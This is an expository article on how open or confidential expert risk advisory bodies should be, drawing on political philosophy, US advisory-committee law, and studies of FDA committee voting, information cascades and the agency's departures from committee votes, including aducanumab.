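# Public versus confidential deliberation in expert risk advisory bodies

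## What an expert panel can keep open or closed

Governments often have to judge risks that their own officials do not fully understand, such as the side effects of a new drug or the likely course of an epidemic. To help them, they appoint expert advisory bodies, groups of specialists whose advice a government or agency is free to reject. Someone must decide how much of a body's evidence, debate, votes and advice the public may see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees on drugs and vaccines whose members debate and vote on camera. In early 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met in private to advise the British government on the new coronavirus, and the government published neither its members' names nor its minutes.

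### Openness as several choices

A panel can be open in some respects and closed in others, and a government makes at least five decisions about what to publish. These cover the members' names and financial interests, the papers they read, their deliberation (the discussion in which they exchange evidence and reasons before settling their advice), their votes, and the final advice. Each can be published at once, later or never, which allows 243 combinations. The government also has to decide on attribution, meaning whether the record shows which member said or voted what. Minutes reporting that "some members doubted the data" reveal a disagreement but protect the members who disagreed by not naming them, as does a tally of nine votes to four.

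Some real and proposed schemes mix these elements in unexpected ways. *Secret Government* (2021), a book about legislatures, argues for debate behind closed doors. In a passage quoted in the essay *Your Book Review*, the book proposes letting citizens know how many legislators voted for and against each bill, but not how any of them voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) recounts the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's description of the Polish Permanent Council, which in the late eighteenth century took an open vote and then a secret one on the same question.

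Secrecy from the public is also different from secrecy between members. FDA committees now use simultaneous voting, in which members vote at the same moment and learn one another's votes afterwards. Members cannot copy a respected colleague's vote, but everyone, including the public, can then see who voted how. When the chair of a closed panel goes round the table, the public hears nothing, but the last member to speak has heard all the others. Conformity means stating the view that others hold or expect instead of the one a member's own evidence supports. It can be widespread in a closed meeting, and a panel can guard against it while meeting in public.

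### Arguments for publicity

Philosophers developed the case for publicity with rulers, legislators and voters in mind, so applying it to scientists takes some care. Immanuel Kant proposed a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, and his test applies to the principle, leaving room for secrecy about the act. For example, police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would defeat its purpose, but keeping the date secret does not make the raid unjust. Kant's test therefore allows a government to close some panel meetings, provided it has a rule for closing them that it could state and defend in public.

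In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that an action that would be wrong if done openly could sometimes be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. A government that followed him in concealing a panel's minutes would also conceal its reasons for doing so.

John Stuart Mill argued that people who know they may have to account for a decision must work out beforehand what they would say, and that this does good even when the audience cannot judge well. This is a fair reply to the complaint that laypeople cannot follow a technical meeting. Bentham was also sympathetic to publicity, but he thought its value depended on whether it put a person under the influence of the many or of the few. He favoured secret ballots in elections because an open vote left the voter at the mercy of particular interests. The same concern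 applies to a drug committee, because its audience includes both patients and the manufacturer, which may be funding a member's next study.

Defenders of openness expect it to improve accountability, let outsiders correct errors and expose conflicts of interest. A recent American case bears on the first two. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, an April 2026 analysis from the journal *Nature*, describes how the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers in 2025 to review climate science, all of whom had challenged the scientific consensus. The Department of Energy did not announce the group, which deliberated in private, so climate scientists could criticize its report only after publication. E-mails that came out in a lawsuit then showed that the department's own reviewers had already called findings in it "misleading" and "factually incorrect". In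 January 2026 a court ruled for the two advocacy groups that had sued. The trouble began with the choice of members, and the same five people might have written much the same report in open meetings, but outsiders could not object to the membership until they knew the panel existed.

The political theorist Jon Elster added a psychological argument, which he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers find it awkward to appeal to their own interests in front of an audience, so they look for reasons that refer to the public good. They must then stick to those reasons later or look opportunistic. Some come to believe what they say, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another.

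The evidence that deliberating in public makes argument more public-spirited is mixed at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union and Nina Eliasoph's on activists, both of which found more self-regarding argument in public than in private. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer found public-spirited deliberation in the EU's "comitology" committees, which oversee how the European Commission carries out EU law. These committees are the closest of the three settings to an expert panel, and the finding suggests that specialists with little of their own at stake may not need an audience to argue in good faith. When members do have something at stake, an audience can discount what they say only if it knows their interests, which is a reason to publish those interests whether or not the debate is public.

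### Arguments for privacy

Elster himself thought publicity had drawbacks. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, compared the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789. The Americans met in secret. James Madison later explained that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to keep their positions, whereas in private they held an opinion only as long as they thought it true. Madison's notes record some excellent reasoning and some hard bargaining. The French debated in the open and always appealed to the public interest, yet many of them spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Radical delegates had insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Elster concluded that constitution-makers should discuss in closed committees and then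 debate in an open plenary session, so that any deal has to withstand public scrutiny.

An expert panel has less to trade than a constitutional convention, so the bargaining that Elster feared from secrecy should be less of a problem. But deliberating in public can still make panel members stubborn. A toxicologist who has declared a chemical safe on the record has a reputation to lose by changing sides an hour later. Economists use the term "reputational concern" for an expert's interest in looking competent to observers, which can differ from the interest in giving accurate advice. This concern can also discourage a member from contradicting an eminent colleague who has already spoken. The philosopher Onora O'Neill extended the worry from meetings to documents in her 2002 Reith Lectures. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), quotes her warning that people who know everything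 they write will become public "may massage the truth", and that bland, evasive statements may replace honest ones.

In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers credited publicity with two good effects. It makes speakers find the best reasons they can for their position (the Socratic effect) and choose reasons that a varied public could accept (the democratic effect). But she argued that publicity also favours "plebiscitary" reasons, meaning shallow or manipulative ones that please a crowd. Meeting in private reduces the pressure to use them, but lets in narrow, self-interested reasons that would not survive in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a group in private also needs common ground, and may settle for shallow reasons to get it. Chambers's "Rhetoric and the Public Sphere" traces the problem with publicity back to Plato's attack on rhetoric.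 A speech to a mass public cannot be a dialogue, because the public cannot answer. Members of a televised panel face a version of this problem when they talk to the camera instead of to each other.

These arguments justify less secrecy than their users sometimes suppose. Madison's concerns a person whom the public identifies with a position, so publishing minutes without names would meet much of it. Chambers's concerns speech to an audience. Delayed publication (release after a fixed period or event) at least removes the audience from the room, though a member who expects a transcript in five years may still speak with its readers in mind. Neither argument is a reason to hide the membership, the members' interests or the evidence papers. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, treats secrecy and transparency as complementary in a democracy, and for panels that seems right. The remaining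 dispute is about whether to publish the discussion and the attributed votes. That depends on how experts actually behave in private, which philosophy cannot settle.

### The American rule

In the United States, a general law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), governs what advisory committees can keep open or closed. Congress passed it in 1972, after advisory committees had multiplied with little consistency or public scrutiny. A Senate report that year warned that "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers through unmonitored committees (quoted in Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). The act generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal workforce. There were 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

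The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) makes openness the default for most of the elements. Every meeting must be open, with advance notice, and anyone may file a statement. The public may inspect the committee's working papers, drafts and reports, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. Detailed minutes must list those present, the matters they discussed and the conclusions they reached. The law does not require the minutes to show who said what, but anyone in the room can see who is speaking.

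The rules on disclosing members' interests are weaker. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, members who serve as temporary government employees must file financial disclosures with their agency, but members who represent an industry, a union or some other group do not have to, because they are expected to take a side. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) notes that members may also meet privately to gather information or draft position papers, and that critics suspect agencies of using this exception to do real business by e-mail.

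An agency head may close all or part of a meeting, but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. This comes close to what Kant's test asks for. The permitted grounds come from another law, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, and the U.S. Code lists ten. Those that matter most to a risk panel are:

- properly classified matters of national defense or foreign policy
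- matters that another statute protects
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- personal information whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy
- information whose early release would set off financial speculation or seriously frustrate a planned agency action

ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes that the act protects deliberation only in defined circumstances, such as pending litigation or the premature release of an agency's plans. An agency cannot close a meeting simply because members would speak more freely in private or because the discussion would embarrass the agency.

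Although open meetings are the default, the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* reports that 71.1% of advisory committee meetings were closed in the 2014 fiscal year. Scientific American explains that most committees at the Department of Health and Human Services review grant applications, which is confidential work, so a high share of closed meetings does not necessarily mean that policy advice is being given in private. The recent fall in open meetings is harder to explain by grant review. The department averaged 255 open meetings a year over the previous decade but held 91 in 2025, when it also disbanded 77 committees. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the administration ended more than 100 science committees across the government, and that the White House called them "redundant,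 unnecessary, or ineffective". One of them, on long COVID, had never met. FACA can require a committee's meetings to be open to the public, but for most committees it does not require the government to hold any.

### Hazardous information

All the arguments so far assume that the evidence itself is safe to read, which is not always true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. That definition is wide, and his catalogue includes threats to a firm's intellectual property and even embarrassment. The narrower term "hazardous information" is more useful for expert panels. It means true information whose spread could help someone cause serious harm, such as a method for making a virus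 more contagious.

Hazardous information differs from the other two kinds in whom it hurts and whether delay helps. Embarrassing information hurts the official or expert who made the mistake, and exposing mistakes is much of the point of accountability. A leaked trade secret hurts a company, which can sue, and the secret often loses its value once the product is on sale. Hazardous information endangers people who had no part in the panel's work, and nobody can recall it once it is out. Delaying its release may do little to reduce the danger, though delay does much to help panel members speak candidly. A recipe for a pathogen could be just as useful to an attacker in five years, unless a vaccine or another defense exists by then.

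Redaction, the removal of particular passages from a document the panel otherwise publishes, also has limits, which Bostrom's categories help explain. A data hazard comes from specifics that an editor can cut, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can remain after the specifics are removed, because a capable reader who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print when an authoritative source singles them out from many less promising ways of doing harm. A risk panel is especially prone to creating this hazard because its job is to identify the worst dangers, and a ranked list of a country's vulnerabilities is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Clumsy secrecy can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices it learns that there is something worth finding.

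None of FACA's ten grounds for closing a meeting mentions hazardous information as such. An agency can close a session on classified research, but it may have no ground for closing one on a university laboratory's unclassified result, unless another statute protects the result or the agency can argue that disclosure would frustrate a planned action. The agency must also explain a closure, and a precise explanation may reveal the secret. Agencies already face an extreme form of this problem with freedom-of-information requests, and sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even this refusal can pass Kant's test, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and that some procedure checks how officials use them.

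## FDA advisory committees and the 2007 change to simultaneous voting

The FDA's advisory committees are among the most open expert panels. They meet under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and anyone can read verbatim transcripts of members' remarks and see how each member voted. Members announced their votes aloud, one after another, until 2007, when the agency introduced the simultaneous voting it uses now. The transcripts cover both periods, so researchers have compared hundreds of votes to estimate how often experts follow their colleagues instead of their own evidence.

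### How a meeting runs

The FDA decides many applications without consulting an advisory committee. It convenes one for its hardest decisions, for instance when trial results conflict and patients have no other treatment, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*. A standard drug committee has 11 members who serve four-year terms, according to Urfalino and Costa's *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (2010). One member represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry and cannot vote. The FDA often adds temporary members who know the disease in question, and usually 6 to 18 members vote.

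Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each prepare briefing documents containing the trial data, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the product once it is on sale. The FDA publishes its own documents shortly beforehand. Gibbs and Gibbs (2018) note in *PMA Advisory Panels*, an analysis of medical device panels, that financial analysts read them carefully. The agency also writes the questions on which the committee will vote, usually whether the product works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

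The meeting usually lasts a day. The company and FDA reviewers each present their case, and committee members question both. Registered members of the public may also speak. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes research on 1,481 testimonies at 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023. The researchers found that 43% of the public speakers reported a conflict of interest and that most speakers supported approval. One of the researchers says in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that the hearings are "often very emotional" because many of the drugs treat devastating conditions.

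The members then discuss each question among themselves and vote on it in front of the same audience. Each member states their vote for the record and may explain it. About a month later, the FDA posts a transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

Urfalino and Costa found that many FDA committee members gave no reason for their votes, and that those who did tended to mention one consideration without saying why it outweighed the others. They contrast this with the US Supreme Court, whose judges debate in private but publish their reasoning at length. The public can watch an FDA committee deliberate, but nobody has to write down an argument that an outsider could check step by step.

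### Voting aloud, in turn

Until mid-2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted in turn, each giving their name, vote and any explanation when the chair called on them. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, found that the order followed the seating plan and was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular or temporary. Going first could be uncomfortable. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member called first in one vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

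Members who voted late had already heard their colleagues' answers. The last voter on the arthritis drug Kineret in 2001 pointed out that the count stood at five to two and that "my vote won't swing the balance". At a 2003 meeting on Ariflo, a lung drug, one member thought that everyone's answer should be a qualified no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", adding a condition about follow-up.

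Some chairs treated the vote as a continuation of the debate. At a 2006 meeting on the antibiotic Ketek, the chair told members that they could change their votes after hearing everyone's reasons, and that doing so was "not necessarily a sign of weakness". This approach has some merit, since a member who hears a good argument should be able to act on it.

But voting aloud also let members answer questions that the FDA had not asked. In February 2005, 32 members voted on whether Vioxx, which its manufacturer Merck had withdrawn the year before, could return to the US market. The official result was 17 to 15 in favour. Urfalino and Costa reread the transcript and found that four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, 13 members were in favour and 15 against. In 2006, during a vote on Celebrex for juvenile arthritis, a member asked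 whether he could say yes to short-term use and no to long-term use. The chair wanted one answer, and the member voted no. Four colleagues had limited their approval similarly, but the committee counted all four as yes. Among the 38 votes that Urfalino and Costa examined, only the Vioxx vote had an outcome that depended on such conditional answers.

### The new procedure

The Vioxx vote raised suspicions about the committees. A study for the New York Times found that 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies, and critics of the FDA already thought its committees agreed with manufacturers too readily. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007), a trade report, attributes the reforms that followed to recommendations from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, and to pressure from Congress.

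The committees began voting simultaneously around the start of August 2007, before the FDA had published any guidance on it. The FDA's draft *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* is dated November 2007, and the final version appeared in August 2008. Citeline's *Stand Up and Be Counted* remarked that not everyone seemed to have "got the memo" about the change.

In the final guidance, the FDA gave several reasons for the change. Early votes might build "momentum" and influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and a passionate audience could make this worse. A remark by a member or an official during the vote could sway those who had not yet voted. It could also change the meaning of the question, so that members were no longer all voting on the same thing. The recommended procedure, which is not legally binding, runs as follows:

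1. The briefing papers include the voting questions where possible, so that members can prepare.
2. The chair encourages a full discussion and asks for every member's views, including those of members who cannot vote.
3. The FDA words each question neutrally and without double negatives, and officials answer queries about its meaning.
4. Members all vote at once, by raising their hands, holding up cards or filling in ballots. Nobody discusses the question while the vote is under way.
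5. Someone reads out each member's name and vote for the public record.
6. Members may explain their votes. The chair or the responsible FDA official can reword an unclear question and hold another vote.

With a show of hands, a hesitant member can look around the room before voting, so the votes are not quite simultaneous. Electronic voting solved that problem. Device panels switched from hand votes to electronic ballots in May 2010, according to the FDA's *Summary of Changes to CDRH's Advisory Committee Process* (2010).

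In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2015) named the new method "secret-public" because the votes are secret only while members are casting them. The FDA rejected a fully secret ballot in a single sentence of its guidance, saying that each expert's opinion should be clear and linked to that expert.

In their earlier paper, Urfalino and Costa asked why even the FDA's critics had never proposed a secret ballot as a defence against drug company influence. Bentham's case for secret ballots applies to a doctor who hopes for work on the company's next trial. But a doctor who owns shares in the company gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how she voted, so secrecy would only hide a biased vote. The FDA's conflict-of-interest rules added the two kinds of income together, with a usual limit of $50,000. Urfalino and Costa concluded that the agency and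 its critics both worried about experts who shared a company's interests, against whom a public vote is the better safeguard. Secrecy would also often have failed in practice, because almost half of the votes were unanimous and a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

### Information cascades

The FDA cited research that included *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. In Banerjee's model, people choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who takes those choices into account relies less on their own evidence, so later people learn less from their choice. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model in the same year. An information cascade is a run of identical votes in which later voters rationally ignore their own evidence because of the earlier votes.

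Suppose eleven members have to judge whether a drug is safe, and it is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each member has a private signal, a personal reading of the evidence, which is right 70% of the time and independent of the others. If all eleven vote at once on their own signals, the majority is right whenever at least six signals are right, which has a binomial probability of 92.2%.

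Now suppose that they vote in turn. Each member picks the answer that looks more probable given the earlier votes and their own signal, and follows their own signal if the two answers look equally probable. The first member votes on her signal. The second also votes on his, because if it points the other way, the two signals cancel out. The first two votes therefore reveal two signals. If those votes differ, the third member is in the same position as the first. If they agree, he has two signals on one side and at most one on the other, so he votes with the first two whatever his own signal. The fourth member can work this out, so she learns nothing from the third vote and faces the same choice. Once one answer leads by two votes, a cascade has started, and every later member votes for that answer regardless of their own signal.

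Before a cascade starts, both votes in a pair are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time. The other 42% of the time they split, and the process restarts with the next pair. The chance that a correct cascade starts within the first ten votes is therefore 0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴), or 83.4%. All five pairs split 1.3% of the time. The eleventh member then decides, and is right 70% of the time, which adds 0.9 percentage points. The majority is therefore right about 84.3% of the time.

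| Eleven members, signals 70% accurate | Voting at once | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Chance of a unanimous vote | 2.0% | 58.0% |
| Chance that a unanimous vote is right | 99.99% | 84.5% |

When the members vote in turn, only about 3.4 of the eleven votes, on average, depend on the voter's own signal. The committee is right only slightly more often than five people voting at once, who would be right 83.7% of the time. An agency that treated an eleven-to-nothing vote as eleven independent judgments would be far too confident, because the last nine votes add no information to the first two. This happens even though no member in the example is timid or careless and each makes the best guess available.

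### Why cascades may not happen

Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione (2000) showed that voters who care only about the group's decision need not lose information by voting in turn. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, their paper extends predictions about simultaneous voting to sequential voting. The argument depends on when a vote changes the decision.

The third member in the earlier example has heard two yes votes, but her own signal favours no. If she cares only about whether the committee's majority is right, her vote matters only when the other ten split five to five. If the others all vote on their own signals, such a split means that their evidence balances exactly, despite the two early yes votes, so her own signal should decide. She can therefore safely vote no, and if all the members reason this way, the majority is right 92.2% of the time in either procedure.

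This proves that members can vote in turn without losing information, but they may not do so in practice. The assumptions also fit an FDA committee poorly. The majority's vote is not binding, and the agency considers the discussion as well as the count, so a vote can matter without being decisive. Each vote is also recorded under the member's name. A member who wants her own vote to turn out right, even if she is not concerned about her reputation, has the same reason to use the earlier votes as the people in Banerjee's model.

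Both theories also leave out the hours of discussion before the vote. If the eleven members had told one another everything they knew, they would all vote the same way, whatever the voting order, and would be right 92.2% of the time. A unanimous vote may therefore mean that members copied one another or that they shared what they knew during the discussion. A count of unanimous votes alone cannot distinguish between the two.

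### Unanimity before and after 2007

Three studies compare votes from the two periods, and all of them find less unanimity after the change.

| Study | Period | Voting questions | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 2005–2009 | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 1996–2014 | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1999–2016 | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

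The samples overlap, so the three findings are not independent. Urfalino and Costa had only 38 votes from before the change and 83 from after, and a nine-point gap could easily arise by chance in samples that small. Their figures are more useful for showing where the new dissent appeared. Majorities of at least 75% that fell short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35% of votes, while the combined share of these and unanimous votes barely changed, from 69% to 71%. Committees still mostly agreed, but one or two members more often voted openly against the majority.

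Abstentions rose as well, from 0.5% of individual votes to 4.1%. Urfalino and Costa suspect that the end of voting aloud was responsible, because members who would once have said "yes, but" now had to press a button, and some may have abstained instead. They also found few signs that earlier votes changed members' minds. Before the reform, 15 votes changed across five meetings, ten of them when a committee voted again on the painkiller Bextra. Renewed discussion or members' comments explained these changes better than the running count did. However, transcripts cannot rule out the influence of earlier votes, because they don't record when a member silently decides against a planned no vote.

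Newham and Midjord tried to detect those silent changes statistically. They collected 10,466 individual votes, covering 375 questions under the old procedure and 438 under the new one. After adjusting for differences such as the view of the FDA's own reviewers, they found that members voting in turn were about six percentage points more likely to match the previous vote than members voting simultaneously. Since that could have other causes, they built a model in which some members vote only on their own evidence and others also consider the earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes, where copying is impossible, to help estimate how accurate and how cautious members were. They then used the exact order of yes and no votes in the earlier period to estimate how many members had been following earlier votes.

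They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. They also estimated that a member's own evidence favored the wrong vote about 20% of the time. At that error rate, the simple theory predicts roughly 17% herd votes in the eleven-member example, so FDA experts seem to have herded about half as much as it predicts. In a simulation of drugs that looked promising from the start, voting in turn still raised the share of unanimous results from 28.5% to 42.6%.

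Fifty-five percent of temporary members considered earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. The FDA brings in many temporary members for their special knowledge of a disease, so herding may have deprived it of some of the opinions it most wanted. Using their model rather than the drugs' later safety records, Newham and Midjord also calculated that committees would reach the correct assessment more often by voting simultaneously, especially when members' evidence was weak.

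### Changes in the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who will hear other people's votes before casting her own can put less effort into the discussion and learn from the votes later. When everyone votes at the same time, she has to ask her questions beforehand. If this explanation is right, the new procedure should have changed what members said as well as how they voted.

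To test this, the researchers used software that places words as points in a space, with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words in each of 563 meetings were spread. The spread rose sharply between 2006 and 2008, which suggests that committees were covering a wider range of subjects. The proportion of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. In the statistical analysis, the wider discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. This does not rule out herding, because the remaining effect was nearly half the original and had a wide margin of error, making it easily compatible with the 9% that Newham and Midjord estimated.

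The same study has the only direct evidence on the quality of the advice. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 reviewed under the old procedure were later withdrawn for safety or efficacy problems, compared with 5 of 145 reviewed under the new one. Of the drugs that started without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 reviewed under the old procedure later received one, compared with 6 of 68 under the new. Committees recommended 67.2% of drugs before the change and 72.1% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. Older drugs have had more time for problems to emerge, and in an analysis that allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Nobody can check how often committees rejected good drugs, because few rejected drugs reach the market.

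All these comparisons are limited because the FDA changed every committee at about the same time, leaving no group under the old procedure, and voting was not the only thing that changed. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* describes 2007 proposals on members' eligibility and on publishing the interests for which the agency had granted waivers. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Announces Improved Transparency, Public Disclosure Policies* (2008) reports that the final package of August 2008 included tighter limits on conflicts of interest. Members were also working in the aftermath of Vioxx, which may have made them more willing to dissent. The *Management Science* study adjusted for members' conflicts and experience, and found similar results when it was limited to the three years on either side of the change. The voting procedure is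 therefore a likely cause of at least part of the fall in unanimity, though some other change in 2007 could have contributed.

One apparent exception, a study by Gibbs and Gibbs, does not test the 2007 change. They compared 37 device panels from before May 2010 with 52 from after it and found no increase in divided votes. The average share of yes votes rose from 71% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. They took 2010 as the year when device panels stopped voting in turn, but according to the FDA, the panels switched that year from a simultaneous show of hands to an electronic ballot. Their earlier group therefore probably includes both votes taken in turn and simultaneous votes. Also in 2010, the FDA replaced the vote on whether to approve a device with separate votes on its safety, its effectiveness and its balance of benefit and risk.

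### Influence before the vote

Members can follow one another for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, the political scientist Andrew Saab studied the votes that FDA committee members cast in turn. Saab concludes that even experts want to conform to their group, and that this desire can override their own judgment. Simultaneous voting stops members from conforming to votes they have just heard, but they still vote after listening to one another for most of a day.

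The order of speaking may matter too. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied divided votes on the FDA's circulatory devices panel from 1997 to 2005. They found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, according to RAPS (2013), a professional society for people who work in regulation. In a simple cascade, late voters would join the majority. The pattern also held when the panel voted simultaneously, so hearing earlier votes cannot fully explain it. Perhaps the first speakers win over enough colleagues to form a majority before the others speak.

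A member who wants to fit in can often guess from the discussion which way the vote will go. To learn members' independent views, the FDA would have to ask for them before the discussion, perhaps in writing, but its guidance on voting includes no such step.

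## How the FDA uses its committees' public votes

After a committee votes, FDA staff make the decision and are free to reject the advice. They learn from the vote how outside specialists weigh the evidence. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the FDA also cites supportive votes to strengthen its credibility, as it did when it authorized a COVID-19 vaccine for children. Outsiders can compare the vote with the agency's decision and see that it has something to explain when the two differ.

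### How often decisions match votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on whether to approve a product, approve a new use for one, or take a safety measure. The FDA went against the committees' advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

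According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 cases. Of these, 48 concerned new products, and the agency later approved 29 of them, so many of the disagreements were about when to approve a product. The FDA was more lenient in 21 cases, but in only eight of these did it approve a new product that the committee had opposed. In another 12, it failed to take a safety measure within a year after the committee backed it. The committees held only 27 meetings on safety measures in all, so they had much less influence over products already on sale.

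Daval and colleagues looked only at human drugs, but over a longer period, 2010 to 2021. In 298 of the 409 meetings they could compare a vote with what the FDA did, and the two matched 88% of the time. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
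| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

The later figures exclude eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. A third of the drugs that committees voted against eventually reached the market. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Companies can gather new evidence in two years, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. However, the FDA seldom asked them to review the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs. The committees favored approving all eight, including six they had first voted against, and the FDA approved them all.

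If the FDA had approved the same number of drugs within a year without regard to its committees' votes, about 55% of its decisions would have matched the votes by chance. The actual figure was 86%, but the committees' influence is only one possible reason for the difference. Daval and colleagues suggest that members may be good at predicting what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organize the meeting to favor the decision it wants. Members also read the FDA reviewers' analysis before they vote, so the agency probably influences their votes in part.

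Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's recommendation when the committee was divided than when it was united. If officials treat the vote margin as a measure of how strong the case is, the margin needs to reflect members' independent judgments, which simultaneous voting makes more likely.

The FDA also decides whether to ask for advice at all. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*), so the high rate of agreement came to apply to few of the agency's approvals. In 2021 the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorized one without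 consulting it again. The expense of meetings and the disruption of the pandemic may explain the decline, but the FDA can also avoid a vote it expects to be awkward by not holding the meeting.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from a committee vote concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen halted its trials in 2019 because the results were disappointing, then argued months later that a new analysis showed a possible benefit (Roll Call, *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug*, 2022). The FDA took the drug to its neurology committee on November 6, 2020. A company and the FDA's reviewers normally write separate briefing documents, but for this meeting they wrote one together.

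No committee member voted to recommend traditional approval, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022). On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, which allowed the agency to rely on the drug's effect on a proxy for clinical benefit rather than proof that patients did better. Several committee members resigned in protest.

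The FDA considered traditional approval for nine months before it switched to the accelerated route, and it approved the drug three weeks later. The committee had met long before the switch and voted on a different question, so in a narrow sense the FDA did not contradict its vote. The agency could have called the committee back to consider accelerated approval.

The public part of the process gave critics their first evidence. After the meeting, the advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to the FDA about its apparently close collaboration with Biogen, and the agency began an internal review. Two House committees started their own investigation after the approval and obtained more than 500,000 documents, according to Public Citizen. They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and another 66 calls and exchanges that staff had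 not properly documented. The FDA could not say how many meetings there had been, because it had no clear record of the informal ones.

The documents also showed that, as the two sides wrote the briefing paper, Biogen saw the FDA's responses in advance and FDA staff drafted passages that then appeared in the company's part. The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance", given how much its own offices disagreed about the drug. According to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*, Biogen noted that the same review found no evidence that the company's contacts with the agency before it applied had been inappropriate.

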